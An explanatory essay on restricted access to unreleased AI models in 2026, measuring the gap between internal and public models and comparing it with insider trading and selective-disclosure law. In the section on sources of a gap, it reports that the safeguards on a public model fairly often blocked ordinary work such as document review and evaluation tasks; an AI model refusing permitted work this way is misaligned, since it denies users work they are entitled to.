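# Privileged Access to Unreleased AI Models: Profit, Power and the Lessons of Insider Trading Law

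## Restricted AI models, insider trading and selective disclosure

A restricted AI model is one that only its developer and, in some cases, selected outsiders can use. A public model is one that practically anyone can use or buy access to. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have run both kinds at the same time since the spring of 2026. This is usually called tiered access, which means that different groups get different models, or the same model at different times or with different limits. The access gap is the difference in capability between the best restricted model and the best public model at a given moment. The lag is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its availability to the public.

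Securities law has long dealt with a seemingly similar problem, in which some people know something important before the rest of the market does. Most countries with a stock exchange forbid insiders to trade on such knowledge, and in the United States a separate rule bars listed companies from sharing it with favoured investors first. Does lasting privileged access to unreleased AI models give its holders unearned profit and power in the same way, and would any of the law's remedies work there too? No settled literature connects insider trading law with access to AI models, so any comparison here not attributed to a named work is inference.

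### How the tiers arose

OpenAI withheld a language model as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. GPT-2 continued a given text in plausible English, and OpenAI said people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on November 5. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

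The next delays, for GPT-4 and o1, were due more to testing than to any policy of withholding. Both models were intended for public release from the start. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released on March 14, 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, revealed the same day that its Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4 for about five weeks. OpenAI released o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as a preview on September 12, 2024 and in full on December 5. The press had reported on a precursor inside the company in November 2023.

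When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker could use the same skill to find flaws to exploit. Anthropic therefore gave it to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

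OpenAI had initially based access on the user rather than on the model. On February 5, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it described a pilot scheme for giving trusted security workers more help than other users get. On April 14 it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that is more permissive with vetted users' requests for defensive security work. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), interpreted this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview on May 7, two weeks after the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

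In June the restriction spread from these special variants to OpenAI's main product line. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated June 26, announced that the company was limiting the whole GPT-5.6 series, at the US government's request, to a small group of trusted partners whose identities it had shared with the government. In it, OpenAI promised general release within weeks and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, went first to members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, on September 3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that other users were annoyed and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and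 promised broader access soon.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one Mythos-class model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 has a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic suspended both versions for a time, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved, according to the list of past announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. New pairs came out on September 1 and November 9, and the current pair is Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

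### The tiers in December 2026

A developer's own staff get access to a new model first. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers used the two models before their release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that its protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Both claims come from Anthropic, and outsiders learn about staff use mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

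Governments test restricted models, use them, and have a say in who else may use them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, and to the UK AI Security Institute so that both could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. The American centre later examined GPT-5.6 before its wider release, and Quartz (2026) described the outcome as a government-curated access list. On government use, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos Preview.

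That expansion, on June 2, increased the number of selected partners from about 50 organisations to about 200, adding organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. There was no formal way to apply. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Since October 6 there has been one, and the line between a selected partner and a vetted user has blurred. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels, all of which include Mythos 5.2 but differ in how much security work the safeguards let through:

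| Level | Who can apply | Approved users | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | No default limit for organisations | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access, for those who attack systems with permission in order to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | No target; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

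An individual bug hunter who has a passport and a paid subscription can thus apply for a model that in April was open only to a few dozen institutions. The original Glasswing members move to the top level. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic also has a parallel programme for life scientists, and OpenAI has continued to produce variants for vetted defenders, including GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, which Axios covered in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

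The general public can buy Fable 5.2, which for most purposes is equivalent to Mythos. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the classifiers, and that in those sessions the public model performed in effect as well as the restricted one. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, the current versions score 74.6% and 75.3%. An accountant therefore loses little or nothing by being outside the vetted group. A researcher who studies viruses or software exploits may lose a great deal, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the safeguards automatically send many queries in those fields to less capable models. Ordinary business customers can still get some of the restricted capability through Claude Security, a product open to every Claude Enterprise customer. It runs on Mythos but does not give customers direct use of the model, according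 to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair.

The last group uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Nobody vets these users, and a developer cannot take back a model that people have already copied. But open-weight models usually lag behind the most capable models.

Price has little to do with who gets the vetted tier and who gets the public one. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) and $40 per million output tokens for both Mythos 5.2, which requires permission, and Fable 5.2, which is public. Staff differ from everybody else in getting access to models earlier, and the public cannot see what it is missing in the meantime.

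### Insider trading, selective disclosure and rent

Suppose an executive at a drug company learns on Monday that the trial of a new medicine has succeeded. The company will announce the result on Thursday. She buys 10,000 shares at $20, the price jumps to $30 on the news, and she gains $100,000. The people who sold to her would have held out for more if they had known the result, which she knew only because of her job. This is insider trading, which means trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty. Information is material if a reasonable investor would think it important, and nonpublic if the market does not yet have it. European law does not require a breach of duty and forbids trading simply while possessing inside information.

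Suppose a kitchen appliance maker's quarterly sales are falling far short of forecasts. Two days before the company announces this, its finance director tells one analyst, whose reports have always been favourable. The analyst warns a few clients, who sell at $50. When the news comes out, the price drops to $42, and whoever bought from those clients has lost $8 a share. The company has not traded, but it has given the analyst information as a favour and may hope for another favourable report in return. Giving important information to some market participants before others is called selective disclosure. Regulation FD, a US rule from 2000, bars listed companies from selectively disclosing such information to market professionals and to shareholders likely to trade on it.

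Part of the gain in such cases is what economists call rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring about the work or investment, obtained because others are shut out. If a firm would have built a machine for an expected return of $100 million, and earns $130 million because nobody else can get one, the extra $30 million is rent. The first $100 million is not rent, because the firm would not have built the machine without the prospect of earning it. The executive's gain looks like almost pure rent, because she already had a salary for doing her job. Rent is much harder to identify for an AI lab, because training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, is very expensive, and the hope of being ahead is part of what attracts the money. The rent may also go to the lab's customers. If Anthropic sells Mythos at the public price, a customer probably keeps whatever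 extra it earns from having access.

### Executive, favoured analyst or better machine

Like the executive, a lab with a better model than everyone else can act on an advantage that the people on the other side of a deal lack and may not know about. If its staff used an unreleased model to pick shares, those who sold to them might feel as the drug company's shareholders did. But the executive owed those shareholders a duty, and it is not obvious that a lab owes any duty to strangers it trades with or rivals it outcompetes. The executive's advantage also ends with Thursday's announcement, whereas a model keeps producing new advantages. Ending the lab's lead would mean giving others the model itself, and in Mythos's case that would also give them a tool for breaking into other people's computers.

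The appliance maker example is closer to what happens with partners. Anthropic chose JPMorganChase as a launch partner for Mythos Preview, while a rival bank outside the programme had to ask for access. Anthropic had a better reason than the finance director, since it wanted the owners of critical systems to find their flaws before attackers did. That reason covers defensive work, but it would not obviously cover a partner using the same model to get ahead of competitors.

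A lab may also simply be a firm with a better machine. A carmaker with a faster assembly line does not have to lend it to other carmakers, and the prospect of keeping it is a good part of why the carmaker built it. On this view there is nothing to remedy. Because this is the ordinary view of commerce, anyone proposing a remedy has to rebut it. It looks weaker if the gap lasts for years, if today's restricted model helps its owner build the next one before anybody can catch up, or if a firm's place in the market comes to depend on permission from a lab or a government. The answer may also differ by tier of access, with a lab's staff more like the executive and its partners more like the analyst's clients.

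Much of this depends on facts, starting with how far restricted models are ahead of public ones, because a lead of a few weeks would hardly justify a new rule. The next question is how early access leads to profit and political power. Those answers are needed before asking what insider trading law forbids, whether the ban does any good, and how far the comparison holds. There is then evidence from Regulation FD on what happens when companies must tell everyone at once, and from markets that openly sell a head start on the alternative. The choice of a rule for AI access depends on both, as do its exceptions for models too dangerous to release. The last problem is how to enforce the rule.

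## Measuring how far restricted models are ahead

The simplest measure of an access gap is the lag in months. The dates are easy to check once a company has published them, but the lag does not measure how much better the newer model is. The starting date can also be unclear, because a model finishes the main phase of its training well before anyone uses it for work.

A capability index compares the models themselves. The research group Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 5-point lead equals about 4.3 months (5/14 of a year). Because the index is an average, it would probably barely reflect the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. The value of a point also depends on the task. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of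 AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue that a marginally better model can bring outsized gains in zero-sum contests such as algorithmic trading or a lawsuit. A better model adds almost nothing on tasks that computers have already mastered, as they had with reading handwritten digits by the early 2000s.

Uplift, or how many times faster people work with a model than without it, is closer to what a rule-maker wants to know. If a lab's staff work three times as fast with their model and outsiders work twice as fast with theirs, the ratio is 1.5. But uplift is hard to measure. The safety group Redwood Research was sceptical when an Anthropic staff survey suggested that Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long people had spent answering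 it. Uplift also differs between kinds of work. A programmer who writes code four times as fast may wait just as long for experiments to finish.

### Five sources of a gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post about safety researchers outside the labs, lists five reasons why outsiders may have worse models than a lab's employees. Its author expects the most important to be non-release, where the best internal model is never sold or goes only to partners such as the military. The author thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that practically anyone could buy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since sold several stronger models to the public, so this did not happen.

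With deployment lag, staff get the model first and everyone else gets it later. The author guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and expected the delay to grow as governments became more involved in release decisions.

Safeguards can produce a gap without any lag, as they did between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards kept handing their tasks to a weaker model. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, this happened every time. Several commenters on the post about third-party access disagreed with its view that safeguards were unlikely to matter much. One, a strategy researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote that Fable fairly often blocked ordinary work such as reviewing documents. Anthropic also has a safeguard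 of this kind on the development of frontier language models (Anthropic, 2026). One commenter suspected that blocks on this kind of research had more to do with competition than with safety. If so, they would be much harder to defend than a block on writing malware.

Cost and rate limits are a more ordinary source of the gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, reported that a 36-hour research run inside a lab used 31 million tokens, while a $200 monthly subscription allows at most about 3 million in the same time. But 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices, which an outside firm with a moderate budget could pay. This part of the gap therefore depends more on a user's budget than on insider access.

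The author put elicitation last. This means getting more out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of a particular task). A lab can do this for its own coding work, while outsiders often have to use the model as it comes. The author doubted that this would matter much, because skills learned on the lab's tasks should carry over to similar ones. A commenter replied that fine-tuning matters much more to people who study the models than to people who use them.

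### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

The post also tries to convert a lead in months into uplift, using numbers from an AI Futures Project model that forecasts how much AI will speed up software research and development. The two ratio columns below are calculated from the post's figures.

| Forecast date and stage | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders three months behind | Ratio | Outsiders six months behind | Ratio |
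| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028, AI automates coding | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029, AI beats top experts at nearly all tasks | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In May 2029, outsiders who are three months behind would have the model that insiders had in February. It would make them 84 times as fast as they would be without AI, but insiders would be 20 times faster than the outsiders.

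If U(t) is the insiders' uplift at time t and d is the lag, outsiders have an uplift of U(t − d), and the ratio is U(t) / U(t − d). If uplift doubles every six months, a lag of three months gives a ratio of about 1.4, and it will still be 1.4 ten years later. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks. It is 2 if uplift doubles every three months and 8 if uplift doubles every month. The ratios of 9 and 20 in the table imply that uplift doubles roughly every four weeks and later every three weeks. The argument therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter, and anyone who expects steady exponential growth can accept the three-month lag and reject the conclusion.

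The author put question marks beside the figures of 2 and 1.5 in the first row, and thought the table overstates the gap because AI often helps less with outsiders' work than with software. The dates are also forecasts, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its own much earlier. There is some evidence of acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that this was several months ahead of the schedule in the scenario *AI 2027*. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating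 AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. A doubled pace is similar to the first row of the table but very far from the other two.

### Competition and the length of the lag

Buck and Anders give a much smaller estimate in *How useful is the information you get*, published by Redwood Research. They asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to a safety researcher as a job inside a frontier AI company. Their answer was about 2.5 months, and the employees they asked had a similar view. The estimate is for a researcher who already hears a good deal of industry gossip, so it is presumably too low for most people. It also covers only what insiders know, leaving out the benefit of using new models to speed up their own work.

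Lags between development and release used to be longer. Buck and Anders count about seven months from the end of GPT-4's main training phase to its release, and ten months from the first reports of o1's precursor to the preview of o1. They argue that competition has since made such delays too expensive, because a company that holds back its best model loses customers to rivals that release theirs. They add that this could reverse if one company's AI systems sped up its own research enough to put it safely ahead, since it could then keep its best models for internal use without losing much.

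Mythos fits this argument only partly. According to Buck and Anders, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using it, so outsiders knew fairly soon what it could do. They waited about three months to use a public model of the same class, Fable 5, which came out on June 9. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 (Willison, 2026). Competition did not get the model to the public quickly, but the delay was due to its hacking ability rather than a comfortable lead over competitors.

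The later models are harder to explain away. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers events up to mid-July, describes an unreleased "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* suggested that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might be worried about speeding up others.

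On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published fuller figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which charts the company's models since 2023, including three that it had not released. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the scores from the charts. The scores use Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which the public models rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 in November, or about 23 points a year. Because this is faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, the table converts each lead into months at both rates.

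| Month in 2026 | Unreleased model | Best public Claude model | Lead in points | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 23 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The charts date Fable 5.1 to August, although it did not go on sale until September 1. The public got a better model than August's internal one within about a month, when Opus 5.5 came out. By early December, the public still did not have a model as good as September's internal one. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested it in its public configuration and tested Anthropic's own models in their best internal configuration.

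OpenAI is also holding back a better model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, so the difference of 0.029 equals a little over two months of progress. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would have equaled almost 16 months. Loss alone is a poor measure of capability, because it doesn't include the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index.

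Competition still seems to be shortening the lag for models that labs intend to sell, as Buck and Anders expected. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months, and a lag of seven months now looks unlikely for such models. But Buck and Anders expected a lab to hold back its best models once it was safely ahead, whereas two close rivals are now holding theirs back at the same time, possibly for safety reasons. Parekh's newsletter summarises an Axios report that many employees of both companies no longer believe their most capable internal models can be safely released. If the companies act on that belief, the lag for those models has no obvious end.

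### What outsiders have been able to measure

Nearly all the figures for unreleased models come from the developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outside look. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. The team did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment shows roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how far its best model is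 ahead of the public one.

Outsiders have been better able to measure restricted models that a developer chose to share. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones", and according to *How good is Mythos?* it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in at least one of ten attempts. METR tested it on long tasks, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a result of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR could therefore hardly have distinguished it from a much better model. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

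Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. For example, its database lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and has no index score for it. Coverage may improve, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees', according to 机器之心.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI found that between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. For each day, it counted back to the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher than every closed model, the average lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, or about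 7 points.

These figures also provide a check on the conversion from points to months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should equal almost seven months, but Epoch AI's direct comparison gives four or six. A conversion like this can evidently be wrong by a few months, which is as large as many of the gaps being measured.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and partly because leading labs do not always release their best models. When a lab holds back its best model, users of open-weight models are behind its staff by the sum of two lags. If internal models are one to six months ahead of public ones, and open-weight models are four to six months behind public ones, that sum is between five months and a year.

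### When a gap counts as sustained

No accepted threshold exists for how long a gap must last before it justifies a rule. A reasonable test is whether the gap lasts longer than a rival needs to catch up, or longer than a user needs to profit from it. If it is shorter than both, it will probably close on its own before anyone gains much.

Past leads show roughly how long rivals need to catch up. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest lead, o1's, lasted only a little over three months. A lead of more than three months is therefore unusual by recent standards and suggests that competitors are not catching up. Mythos Preview had been ahead for about three months when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's internal model from September will have been ahead for more than three months by the end of December,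 unless somebody releases an equally good public model before then.

The time needed to profit varies far more. A trader may need only minutes, while someone looking for software flaws may need a few days or weeks and a drug company may need years. A one-month lead could therefore be enough for the trader but make little difference to the drug company. A lab that uses its best model to build the next one probably needs several months, but it can then start the next round of development ahead.

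The test should therefore cover a lab's successive models together rather than one at a time. A lab can replace its best internal model just before the public gets the old one, so its staff are always ahead even though no model stays restricted for long. In August, September and November, Anthropic had a better model in-house than the ones it sold, though only slightly better in August. Counted across models, its lead had lasted more than three months by early December, perhaps with a short break in September, although publicly available models had overtaken the August model within about a month.

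## How early access turns into profit

People who have a restricted model, or just know about one, can profit from it in at least five ways. They can trade on news about the model before it comes out, or on the model's analysis of public facts. They can also use the model to find software flaws, inventions or proofs before others do, compete with customers who pay for weaker versions, or charge partners for exclusive access. Different people lose out in each case. Economists have studied investment returns closely, but the evidence on the other ways of profiting comes mostly from single cases.

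### Trading on news about a model

The simplest way to profit is to trade on knowledge of a model without using the model itself. Suppose an employee learns that her lab has a model that could replace another company's product. She sells that company's shares short, meaning she borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the price falls when the news comes out, she profits at the expense of whoever bought the shares from her.

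News of this kind can move share prices sharply. After Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos in March 2026, shares in CrowdStrike and six other security companies fell by between 5% and 11% (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Someone who had sold $1 million of these shares short would have gained between $50,000 and $110,000 before costs, though Nolan does not suggest that anyone did so. Security shares had already dropped in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, an experimental code scanner. CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% (B2B News, *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears*, 2026).

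The largest moves came in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Between July 15 and 17, the rival Chinese lab Zhipu AI lost 35.1% of its value and MiniMax, another Chinese rival, lost 17.1%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports these falls without claiming that the release caused them, because on the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely and the war between the United States and Iran escalated again.

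A trader who knows that a model is coming must still guess which companies it will hurt. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell 17% after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, but only 4.6% after Kimi K3. Taboga thinks investors took R1's low reported costs to mean that AI would need fewer chips, but saw K3 as one more model supplier charging the usual price. A trader who expected the same reaction in 2026 would have bet mainly against the wrong company. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of 31 companies, found something similar on a smaller scale. Trading volume roughly doubled around one piece of AI news on February 24, both for the older service vendors that seemed most exposed and for the control group, but only some of the shares fell sharply.

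Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimated the average effect over many releases. They used 380 trillion tokens of AI usage data to find companies whose share prices tend to rise when AI use grows. Around releases by frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies returned 1.7% more over five days than shares in the least exposed. The difference was 0.9% after adjustment for the usual factors that explain returns, and this adjusted figure is only weakly significant. The most exposed companies also returned about 0.34% more per week in weeks without a frontier release, so a trader could have earned about a fifth of the 1.7% without knowing any release date.

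The clearest signs that insiders have used this channel come from prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a model's release by a given date. An employee who knows the date can bet with little guesswork. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and other OpenAI products. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. OpenAI has fired one employee for using confidential information in such markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that US authorities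 have also charged a Google engineer whom they accuse of making over $1 million from bets on what people were searching for.

*ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting such bets, explains that these markets are tempting because anyone can join under a pseudonym and nobody supervises them as closely as a stock exchange. Ordinary shares now offer another opportunity. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Anthropic's publicly traded shares slid on November 20 in a general fall in technology stocks. An employee who knows that the next model is excellent, or that it has failed a safety test, therefore knows something about the value of a listed company. Whether such trading is illegal depends on duties that differ between markets.

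### How much an informed trader can take from the others

A restricted model may also be better at analyzing public information. With the same accounts, court filings and earnings calls as everyone else, its user can work out sooner that a $50 share is worth $54, and buy it from people who would have asked for more had they known. A 1985 trading model by the economist Albert Kyle shows how much such a trader can expect to earn, and at whose expense.

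In the simplest version, everybody trades once. The share's expected value is $50, and its true value typically differs from that by about $4 (the standard deviation, σ_v). Ordinary traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash, and their net order has a standard deviation σ_u of 1 million shares. One informed trader knows the true value. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, not who placed them, and sets a price at which it breaks even on average.

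The market maker protects itself by raising the price when orders to buy exceed orders to sell. In equilibrium it adds λ = σ_v / (2σ_u) per share of net buying, which here is $2 for every million shares. Suppose the share is really worth $54:

- If the informed trader buys 500,000 shares, the price rises to $51 on average, and she earns $3 a share, or $1.5 million.
- If she buys 1 million, the price rises to $52, and she earns $2 million.
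- If she buys 2 million, the price rises all the way to $54, and she earns nothing.

Her best order is therefore 1 million shares. Her expected profit across all the values the share might have is σ_v σ_u / 2, also $2 million. Since the market maker breaks even, the ordinary traders pay all of it. The price moves against them whenever they trade, because the market maker must allow for the chance that their orders are hers. Economists call this loss, and the precautions people take against it, adverse selection.

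If N traders know the same thing and compete with each other, their combined profit is σ_v σ_u √N / (N + 1).

| Informed traders | Expected profit of each | Loss of the ordinary traders | Share of the uncertainty (variance) that the price removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2,000,000 | $2.00 million | 50% |
| 2 | $943,000 | $1.89 million | 67% |
| 10 | $115,000 | $1.15 million | 91% |
| 50 | $11,000 | $0.55 million | 98% |
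| 200 | $1,400 | $0.28 million | 99.5% |

Giving a second trader early access barely reduces the public's loss. With ten traders instead of one, the public loses a little over 40% less, but each trader's profit falls by 94%, so traders who already have access have much more reason to oppose expanding it than outsiders have to demand it. If the members of Project Glasswing had all traded the same shares on the same analysis, its expansion from about 50 partners to about 200 would have halved the public's loss.

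Adding members to an access tier reduces the profit each can make only if the new members compete with the old ones. In a tier made up of one bank, one drug company and one power company, each member may be alone in its own market and earn as much as a sole holder would. Members who collude also trade like a single holder. A rule that only counts how many organisations have access would miss both cases. Wider use of one model can also do harm. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* argues that wider use makes the market more efficient only up to a point, because users of the same model make the same mistakes.

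Kyle's model assumes that one side gains exactly what the other loses, that ordinary traders keep trading however much they lose, and that prices adjust immediately. These assumptions are a fair approximation for shares over a few days. They do not fit a new drug or software product, where customers may benefit as well as the person with early access, or a patent race, where the winner takes everything and the prize does not shrink as more competitors enter.

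### Evidence from investors

Satellite images of car parks are probably the closest thing to a restricted tier that economists have studied. From 2011 the data company RS Metrics sold daily counts of the cars outside large American retailers' shops. Access cost an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and such vendors typically sold to a few hedge funds. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 retailers with 67,078 shops up to 2017. In the three days around its earnings report, a retailer's shares did nearly 3% worse than the market if its car parks had been unusually empty during the quarter, and 1.6% better if they had been unusually full.

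In the five trading days before a retailer reported bad news, short sellers borrowed more of its shares, while individual investors bought more of them than they sold. Katona and colleagues also compared the retailers covered by the satellites with similar ones that were not, before and after the data went on sale. For the covered retailers, individuals' purchases came to predict the coming news less well, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, as one would expect from Kyle's model. The unequal access thus cost the public money, yet prices did not adjust noticeably sooner on average, although in the model even one informed trader removes half of the uncertainty.

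Professionals without the data lost as well. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, found that active fund managers became worse at picking shares in the covered companies. The decline was greater for managers who relied on industry knowledge or on being near the company, and they responded by selling those shares.

The evidence on generative AI comes from publicly available models. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to extract information from companies' earnings calls and measured how much of each hedge fund's quarterly trading this information explained beyond ordinary financial data. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% in 2024. Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI had abnormal returns (returns beyond what a fund's risks would explain) 2 to 4 percentage points a year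 higher than funds at the 25th percentile. For a $1 billion fund, this is $20 million to $40 million a year. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals earned 2.57% a quarter, while trades that disagreed earned 0.35%.

The measure infers AI use from trades, so a fund whose analysts read earnings calls well might look like an AI user. Sheng and colleagues partly address this by comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT's launch, and by surveying fund managers, whose answers fitted the measure. They also found that small and young hedge funds and other kinds of investment company did not gain, so equal access to a model did not produce equal profits.

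*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment. Between February and August 2023, ChatGPT failed eight times during US trading hours, for two hours on average. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10%, starting about half an hour into an outage, and fell more sharply for companies that had published news that day. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. Volume fell more among institutions than among individual investors, so the tool probably helped institutions more. The experiment is stronger because nobody chose when to lose access, but it measures trading, not profit.

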